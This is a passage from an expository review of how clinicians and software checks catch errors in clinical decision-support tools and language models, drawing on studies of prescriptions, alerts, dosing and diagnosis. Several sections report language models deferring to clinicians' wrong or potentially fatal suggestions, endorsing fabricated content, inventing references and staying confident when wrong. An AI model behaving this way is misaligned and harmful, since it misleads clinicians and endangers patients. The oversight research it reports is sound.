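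Guideline rules use more of the patient's record, such as age and diagnosis. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied rules drawn from package inserts, guidelines and expert consensus at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. In 2024 the software flagged 4.84% of about 2.6 million prescriptions.

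Rule-based checks catch only the errors that the people writing the rules anticipated. Early that year, the Shanghai software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone nasal spray. Pharmacists revised the dose rule for children aged 3 to 11 in April, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors had presumably been prescribing the same doses before the revision, but for months the low count had made their prescribing look sound.

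### Unfamiliar patients and uncertain answers

A learned model returns an answer for any input in the right format, even if the patient barely resembles those in its training data. Developers can add a detector that measures how far a new patient's data lie from the training data and flags, for example, anyone further out than 99% of the training patients. If a model were trained on the 249 men used to derive the Cockcroft-Gault formula, such a detector could flag every woman. Laboratories use simpler checks. Rimac and colleagues recommend that software never release a result automatically if the patient's age or sex is missing, and laboratories may exclude whole groups, such as newborns, from automatic release.

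Such detectors can flag unfamiliar inputs that the system handles correctly and miss familiar ones that it gets wrong. In fault B, for example, a 70-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.1 would look ordinary.

Researchers have also tested whether language models themselves become more cautious when the input changes. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered medical questions and had the option to decline. When the researchers altered the questions, its accuracy fell from 37% to 27%, but the share of questions it declined rose only from 22% to 28%.

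Abstention is a safeguard in which the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. As *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) explains, this trades coverage for risk, so a higher threshold should mean fewer wrong answers but also answers for fewer patients. The paper also distinguishes between asking for more information about the patient and handing the case to a clinician when the system does not answer. In fault B, requesting a new creatinine would be the better response.

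All this depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong, and language models are often confident regardless. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Qwen3-14B declined only 1.3% of the questions after seeing a few worked examples, although its accuracy was 62%. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), language models graded answers to clinical questions. The two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained, so no one could have used abstentions to decide which of their grades to review.

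### Source checks and second models

If a language model bases its advice on a guideline, software can retrieve the relevant passage and check whether it supports each claim. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found 5 of them wrong. Weighted to represent all accepted claims, the error rate was 3.2% (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). None of the five was made up entirely. For instance, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another changed a class IIa recommendation to the stronger class I. A doctor would probably find these errors plausible too. A claim that matches its source exactly may still not apply to the patient.

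A second model can review the first model's output. In the cardiology study, a second model rejected three of the five wrong claims and marked another as unverifiable. Of the claims it disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. With five errors in 100 claims, these rates correspond to 3 of 11 and 2 of 89, so the contrast rests on very few cases. Still, it suggests that human reviewers could sensibly focus on claims where the models disagree.

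Agreement between models is less informative, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two models that both use yesterday's creatinine result can recommend the same wrong dose. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing a better reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that shared errors also limit how many of each other's mistakes a clinician and a model can catch.

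### Checks that block and checks that flag

Plausibility checks can either block an output or deliver it with a warning. Shueh, Chen and colleagues (*DIASENTINEL*, 2026) worked with a Taiwanese hospital to develop DiaSentinel, which uses the second kind. It estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report with recommendations from a diabetes guideline. Four fixed rules compare the report with the calculated risk, the laboratory values, the trends over time and the sources it cites. A language model then checks whether the guideline passages support the recommendations.

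None of these checks changes or withholds the report. If a check fails, a panel opens below the report and shows the claim next to what the data support. The doctor then accepts or overrides the finding.

Shueh and colleagues tested the checks on cases with deliberately inserted errors. The fixed rules found all 12 errors and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. The language model found 16 of 20 unsupported recommendations. It rated three of the four it missed as "uncertain", which the software counts as a pass. The same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, also writes the report, so the report and the check are more likely to share errors. All the cases were synthetic, and Shueh and colleagues do not claim that the results establish reliability in practice.

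The Shanghai hospital used both kinds of check. At the lowest level, doctors saw a reminder and could issue the prescription unchanged. At the middle level, they had to revise it or document a reason, and at the highest level they had to revise it. The share of flagged prescriptions that did not go out was 0.99% at the lowest level, 54.2% at the middle level and 96.9% at the highest. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the problems at the highest level may also have been more obvious. Pharmacists who were online could review the documented reasons, but the prescription went out if they did not respond within 30 seconds.

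Blocking is not always safer than flagging. If a limit check blocks the dose in fault A, a man with a serious infection has no recommended dose until someone finds the unit error, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as a pharmacist who calculates the dose by hand. Blocking therefore suits inputs and outputs that are almost never right, such as a creatinine of 97 mg/dL. A flag is usually better for a value that is merely old, provided the doctor reads it.

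### Alert fatigue

Clinicians often do not act on the software's warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these warnings overall, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

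Many overrides are justified. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system were correct in content but many were not relevant to the patient. These alerts can still do harm. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, leading clinicians to overlook alerts that could have prevented harm, which the literature calls alert fatigue.

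However, a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are fatigued. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes, and found that each additional alert made an override more likely. This is consistent with fatigue, but the software also repeated its warning when a doctor renewed a prescription, and doctors have good reason to continue a drug that a patient has tolerated.

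Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that only 1 of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. That requires someone to judge whether each response was appropriate, which is much more work than counting clicks. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that where researchers have made this judgement, inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

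AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, summarises an older study at a single US institution where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. Almost all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of kidney-related alerts were not. Clinicians could easily make the same mistake with a warning that the creatinine is out of date.

According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, common remedies are to restrict alerts to serious problems and to take the patient's laboratory values into account. The dosing tool could warn about an old creatinine result only if a newer one exists or the patient's kidney function is likely to be changing quickly. This would spare doctors most of the warnings about stable patients, but a filter that is too strict would also suppress some necessary warnings.

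## Which errors a plausibility check can catch and which it cannot

A warning about an old creatinine result is useful because it directs the doctor to a fact that the dosing tool did not use. Many wrong outputs look normal until someone checks them against such a fact, and for some errors nobody at the bedside has it. Whether a plausibility check can catch an error therefore depends less on what caused the error than on what information would reveal it. The table groups errors by that information, with examples from the dosing tool.

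| Type of error | What would reveal it | Example in the dosing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and visible | The output or its inputs alone | A creatinine of 97 mg/dL on the screen |
| Visible with outside information | A fact about the patient that the system did not use | Yesterday's creatinine, when the doctor can open today's |
| Wrong but credible | A better measurement or the original source | 4 g of cefepime a day for a man whose true clearance calls for 2 g |
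| Silent | A review of the patient that nothing prompted | No warning when the creatinine doubles after the doctor has signed the order |
| Small but systematic | Results from many patients | A dose 12% too low for everyone in one group |
| Shared | A source that neither doctor nor system has used | Yesterday's creatinine, when the doctor also knows only that value |

Yesterday's creatinine appears twice because the same fault can be easy or impossible to see, depending on what the doctor knows.

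### Errors that a doctor can see at the bedside

ZEKO mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients and drew criticism for unsafe and incorrect advice. ZEKO does not describe any of the recommendations, but an oncologist can often recognise a plainly unsafe treatment without knowing how the software arrived at it.

Faulty drug warnings are a more ordinary example. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from different healthcare organisations in which software mishandled how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that wrongly included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body. The software might then treat a skin cream like a tablet and warn about an interaction that cannot happen, a mistake the doctor can see from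 the order itself.

Other false warnings look correct until the doctor checks the patient's record. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Some were false because the software did not use patient values such as the QTc, a measurement from the heart tracing that helps show whether a drug combination is endangering the heart's rhythm. A doctor can judge such a warning much better after seeing a normal tracing than from the warning alone.

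The software also searched for interactions over too long a period. Almost half of the warnings concerned two types of blood thinner, and some of the patients had presumably just switched from one to the other. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of all the warnings. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests most of those overrides were reasonable.

### Wrong answers that look right

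A language model can cite a study that doesn't exist, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out that an invented reference reads much like a real one. Comparing the claim with the chart or with physiology may not expose the error, because the invented result can be reasonable for a real drug. The doctor has to look for the study and then check that it supports the claim.

The evidence on fabricated medical content comes mainly from tests, not from reports of harmed patients. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) cites a test in which Omar and colleagues gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts. When a prompt presented fabricated medical content in neutral wording, the models endorsed it in 31.7% of cases. A model could therefore repeat a false statement from a referral letter in its advice to the doctor.

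An error can be credible without any fabrication. Réa-Neto and Vieira describe an intensive care patient with sepsis whose blood oxygen stays low. The team may blame worsening lung inflammation when the real cause is too much fluid, a failing right side of the heart, a clot in the lungs or a new pneumonia. Each explanation makes physiological sense, so physiology alone cannot identify the cause. The team needs a test whose result depends on the cause, such as an ultrasound of the heart.

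### Errors that produce no output

A plausibility check starts from an output, so a missing warning gives the doctor nothing to check. The cases Wright and colleagues collected include both missing and false alerts. The same faulty list of routes could cause both. For instance, if a rule reminds doctors to start a drug that the patient is not taking, the system could count a cream containing that drug as treatment and suppress the reminder. Doctors are likely to complain about a false warning that keeps interrupting them, but they may never notice a missing reminder.

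Radiology offers some protection against software errors because a person usually does the whole task anyway. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software that looks for blood clots in the lungs at a large US health system. If it finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. Radiologists read the scan either way, so they can still find a clot that the software missed.

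The radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. If most patients have no clot, radiologists will agree with most negative results even if they overlook every clot the software missed, so the 97% does not measure how many of those clots they caught.

Nobody routinely repeats a drug warning system's checks in this way. If the system fails to warn, a doctor's only protection is a habit that does not depend on a prompt, such as looking at the latest kidney values before every cefepime order.

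### Cost as a stand-in for need

Some errors cannot be detected by looking at any single patient. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported such an error in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex medical needs for extra care. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for how much care patients needed. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally ill White patients.

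*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* recounts a case in which Black patients were significantly sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The effect on the group was large, even though no individual score looked wrong.

A doctor who saw a middling score for one Black patient had no reason to object to it. The doctor could have found the problem only by comparing many patients with the same score. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians may also not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment in the past.

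Checking the algorithm's predictions against later costs would not have revealed its fault, which was the choice to predict costs in the first place. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. More generally, according to ZEKO, a system can produce biased results even if its data are correct and its software has no faults, because the data may reflect unequal treatment.

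Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that predicted risk more fairly and accurately. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used the case to test a method for spotting a badly chosen outcome early. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses in a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

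The cost algorithm was biased even though it did not explicitly include race, and medical societies have also reconsidered formulas that do. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a 2023 decision by an American Thoracic Society panel against using race and ethnicity in assessing lung disease. The 2019 findings on the cost algorithm come from one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. To find such errors, hospitals need pooled data from many patients, which they have to collect separately from the doctor's check.

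### Why agreement can mean so little

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, can systematically misjudge the condition of people with darker skin, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*. If the software and the doctor both rely on the oximeter's reading, they may share its error and agree that a patient is stable when he is not. A blood sample from an artery could show the error.

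A doctor's agreement is stronger evidence that an output is right if the doctor would be unlikely to agree with a wrong one. Suppose a system gives the right dose for 90% of patients, and a doctor with separate information agrees with 90% of right doses and 10% of wrong ones. The doctor is then nine times as likely to agree with a right dose as with a wrong one, so agreement raises the chance that the dose is right from 90% to almost 99%.

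Now suppose the doctor uses the same data as the system and agrees with 90% of the wrong doses too. Agreement is equally likely whether the dose is right or wrong, so the chance that the dose is right stays at 90%, though the doctor will probably feel more confident.

Most real cases lie in between. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* gives an invented example of 1,000 cases in which the clinician alone is wrong in 80, the model alone in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7. Both are right in the other 845 cases, so agreement would still be useful. At most 15 of 860 agreements would be wrong, though nothing would alert the clinician to those errors.

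A doctor and a system can also fail together without sharing faulty data, because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2024 breast-screening study in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for the software. Engineers found a similar pattern in the 1980s when they tested 27 independently written versions of a program a million times each. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for every program.

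A doctor may still be better at checking a language model than another model is. In a comparison on 2,133 written cases, also cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that harder questions explain little of this trend. The doctor's advantage lasts only while the doctor and the model do not influence each other.

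### When a language model repeats the doctor's guess

Doctors often tell a language model what they suspect before asking for its opinion. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, says so when entering the case, and the model ranks pneumonia first. The doctor takes this as a second opinion, although the model may have only repeated the doctor's suspicion.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports this from a randomised trial with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted the model from the start. The other first wrote down their own diagnoses and entered them with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers.

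Everett and colleagues then compared the model's analyses in 58 cases with diagnoses that physicians had reached on their own. The model's analysis included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. The researchers chose this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, so the result needed confirmation on more cases and newer models.

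In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, first without and then with a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the reasoning left it out, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average.

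The averages hide large differences between models. Misleading reasoning lowered the older GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1% at its highest reasoning setting. A doctor can easily miss the copying because the model presents the material as its own analysis.

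Arguing with a model does not necessarily show who is right. When a clinician argued for a wrong but plausible diagnosis, GPT-4o dropped a correct one in 97% of cases. It also dropped a wrong diagnosis every time the clinician argued for the right one, so its eventual agreement is almost no evidence that a diagnosis is correct. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on dropped a correct diagnosis in only about 6% to 7% of cases, but it accepted a correction in only 26% to 28%.

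A model's stated confidence is not a reliable warning sign. Geduk and colleagues tested five models on 200 cases in dental radiology, without their extended reasoning modes. When the prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist, the models' average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.5%. Their average stated confidence fell less, from 89.6% to 76.7%, and was about the same for right and wrong answers.

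The simplest remedy is to ask the model before telling it what the doctor suspects. Lopez and colleagues also found that adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses in the three models they tested. Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal recommendations that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

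But if the model answers first, the doctor may become attached to its answer. Doctors can reduce both risks by writing down their own view and giving the model only the facts of the case.

### When the check improves on the system alone

A check helps when a doctor rejects a wrong output and finds the right answer. It does harm when a doctor rejects a correct output and replaces it with a wrong one. Both effects can be put into a formula:

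gain = error rate × detection rate × clinician accuracy on those cases

loss = correct-output rate × false-rejection rate × clinician error on those cases

The share of patients with a correct result is the system's own accuracy plus the gain minus the loss. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients. The system is right for 900 of them, and a doctor who rejects its output reaches the right answer 70% of the time.

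| | Detection 60%, false rejection 10% | Detection 30%, false rejection 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Errors corrected | 42 | 21 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 90 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| New errors introduced | 27 | 54 |
| Patients with a correct result | 915 (91.5%) | 867 (86.7%) |

In the first case, the check improves on the system's 90%. In the second, patients would be better off if the doctor accepted everything.

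Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, even a low false-rejection rate affects many patients. The check helps here only if the detection rate is at least 3.9 times the false-rejection rate (9 × 0.3 / 0.7). If unsafe recommendations are treated as wrong ones, the doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulation would fall short of that ratio, with a detection rate of 83% and a false-rejection rate of 29%. Their rates would give an overall accuracy of 88.0% in this example.

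The required ratio rises quickly as systems improve. If the system is right 99% of the time and the other figures stay the same, the detection rate must be about 42 times the false-rejection rate. A doctor who rejects 10% of correct outputs would then do more harm than good even if they caught every error. This supports limiting the doctor to vetoing gross errors.

Raising the detection rate may also raise the false-rejection rate. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. If such a step raised detection from 60% to 70% and false rejection from 10% to 15%, the result in the first case would fall from 91.5% to about 90.9%.

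The most doubtful assumption is that doctors are equally accurate where the system fails and where it succeeds. A system is likely to fail on hard cases, which are often hard for doctors too. If doctors find the right answer for only 40% of the errors they detect, accuracy in the first case falls to 89.7%, slightly below that of the system alone. But a doctor who notices that a dose was based on yesterday's creatinine can easily correct it using today's. If every detected error were that easy to correct, accuracy would be 93.3%.

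The 70% accuracy on wrongly rejected outputs may also be too high. If only one answer is right and the system gave it, a doctor who insists on a different answer is always wrong. Doctors can reach 70% only if they look into the disagreement and often return to the system's answer. If they never returned to it, the first case would end at 85.2%. Holding an output back while looking for the reason for the disagreement is therefore much safer than replacing it.

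The detection rate in the formula is also an average over very different kinds of error. Suppose half of a system's errors are silent, shared or visible only across many patients, and the doctor catches none of them. The detection rate then cannot exceed 50%, even if the doctor catches all the rest.

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors reject outputs, but this count does not show how often doctors reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. In the embolism study, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the drop could reflect learning, with fewer false rejections, or automation bias, with radiologists letting more errors through. After years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

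Follow-up scans are weak evidence of whether the radiologists or the software was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software did not find, both found no clot in 54% of the scans repeated within 30 days. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of all patients had a repeat scan, and they were probably not typical.

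Experiments outside medicine also show that overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well people check an AI's answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Their accuracy may have risen simply because they accepted more of the AI's correct answers.

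In trials, doctors working with a language model have not clearly outperformed the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians with the model scored 85% or 82%, depending on whether they or the model answered first. The model alone scored 87%, a difference that could be due to chance.

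Both trials used written cases, so the doctors could not examine the patient, ask further questions or order tests. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model also received the full case. The trials therefore provide little evidence about errors such as the outdated creatinine, which a doctor can correct by finding information the system never received.

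## Whether clinicians notice wrong advice, and what helps them

In a simulated ward, doctors have the patient and the chart that written cases leave out. Researchers can also write the wrong advice themselves, so they can measure how much of it the doctors stop.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care ward

In 2025, Festor and colleagues published an experiment of this kind with 38 intensive care doctors in London. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses from what the doctor believed was an AI system. The doctor chose again and said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

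Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme over- or underdoses, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152), so roughly four in ten of the recommendations they stopped were safe. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The paper's abstract gives only the 92%, which is correct only if the senior colleague would have stopped the dose.

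Some of the rejections of safe advice probably reflect differences of opinion rather than clinical mistakes. Nobody knows the best doses for a patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely even though they had the same information. Still, the doctors were asked whether to stop the dose, and stopping a dose is a stronger reaction than disagreeing with it.

Unsafe advice also affected the doses the doctors chose. Their noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

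Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, so they had apparently noticed something odd. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations on the screen, or return to the chart or the monitor more often than after safe advice. They had studied the chart and monitor shortly before, and an extreme overdose can be recognised without rereading the chart. In fault B, however, reopening the chart would expose the outdated creatinine.

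Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. This failed 95% of the time. The two doctors who changed their minds were both junior, and each let through an unsafe dose they had first stopped.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. The 83% is best read as the rate at which doctors detected gross errors when they had no time pressure and knew that researchers were watching. They probably could not have distinguished a dose 12% too low, as in fault C, from the differences between their own prescriptions.

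### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A language model can present a wrong diagnosis in fluent, confident prose, which may make doctors more likely to accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. However, researchers have measured how much wrong advice from a language model lowers doctors' accuracy.

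*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

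Doctors given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

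The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy below its level without advice.

Errors that researchers insert deliberately may be easier or harder to notice than those a model makes itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own errors. They built CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites passages to support its answers. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers with their citations, and could then change their own.

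With CORA's advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. In the 48 decisions where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time.

The detection rates in the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Festor and colleagues counted every unsafe recommendation, while Chanda and colleagues included only doctors who already had the right answer. A doctor who starts with a wrong answer and receives another wrong one is much less likely to notice that the advice is wrong.

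### Correct advice that doctors do not take

Doctors can also harm patients by rejecting correct advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were initially wrong adopted a correct answer from CORA only 64.3% of the time, so they failed to benefit from good advice about as often as they gave in to bad advice.

Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, studied advice that was almost always right. They asked 102 Indonesian doctors to sort nine fictional patients into four bands by their risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Each doctor had no help with three patients, an established risk calculator for another three, and a mock-up of an AI tool for the last three. A general practitioner and senior cardiologists had prepared the mock-up's advice.

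Without help, the doctors chose the right band in 44.1% of cases. The established calculator made almost no difference (45.8%), but the mock-up raised the figure to 70.9%. Doctors using the mock-up still chose the wrong band in 89 of 306 cases, and Susanto and colleagues conclude that they had failed to recognise accurate advice.

One possible reason is that the mock-up gave only a risk band and treatment advice, without explaining either. One doctor found it "less convincing" because it did not list the patient's risk factors. Another possible reason is that the two calculators had the same layout and neutral names, so the doctors could not know which one deserved more trust. Language may also have contributed, because the advice was in English while the cases were in Indonesian, and about a fifth of the doctors rated their English reading as basic.

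The doctors followed some parts of the advice more than others. The share of correct prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, rose from 35.3% without help to 64.4% with the mock-up. For aspirin, the share of correct decisions fell from 67.3% to 62.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A single acceptance rate may therefore not show large differences between the decisions a tool supports.

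Telling doctors more about a tool does not necessarily make them more confident in it. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 US primary care doctors in 2023 and early 2024 about a fictional tool called MedAssist. The survey was a sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART). Doctors read a case in stages, which randomly varied the decision (prescribing an antidepressant or referring the patient for an ADHD assessment), the amount of information about MedAssist, and its recommendation.

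More information did not change the doctors' confidence or how effective they thought the tool was. Doctors with previous experience or good knowledge of AI rated MedAssist about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale for improving their confidence and the care they gave, but they did not trust the tool more than other doctors did. Doctors deciding on a prescription said they relied slightly more on their own examination than those deciding on a referral.

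Kim and colleagues did not assign prior experience with AI at random, so doctors who like AI may be more likely to have used it. The survey also measured how doctors felt about invented advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Greater confidence would make a doctor more likely to accept correct advice, but it could do the same for wrong advice.

### Explanations of the output

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that leaving explanations out of decision-support systems threatens core values of medical ethics. They distinguish between explaining how a system works in general, for example by ranking the inputs it relies on most, and explaining which inputs led to a particular prediction. A doctor could use the second kind of explanation to check whether an unusual combination of inputs had produced a false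 prediction.

Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was good at recognising high-risk patients from X-rays but did much worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients. An explanation showing that the prediction depended on the machine would have exposed the error. However, they use this example to show how explanations help developers, who have the time and training to analyse them. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes has much less opportunity to find such an error.

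Experiments with doctors have been less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) in connection with overreliance on incorrect advice. Festor and colleagues, summarising experiments in medical imaging, write that explanations did not help doctors identify biased models. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

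The format of an explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each group diagnosed the same 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without help. The other three received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

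Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in about 30% of cases if they had seen the reasoning, and in 25% to 31% if they had seen only the diagnosis. Those who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Perhaps the list made them think GPT-4 had already considered the alternatives.

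But the format also changed how often GPT-4 was right. It gave the correct diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, in 15 with a single diagnosis, and in 13 with a list, counting only the first item. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against lists than for step-by-step reasoning, but it isn't conclusive about either.

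Citations are another form of explanation, one that doctors can in principle check. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when most of the doctors who rated CORA's citations for a question thought at least one supported its answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time. Otherwise, it was right 65.8% of the time. Relying on a supportive citation is therefore reasonable on average. But when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they did not.

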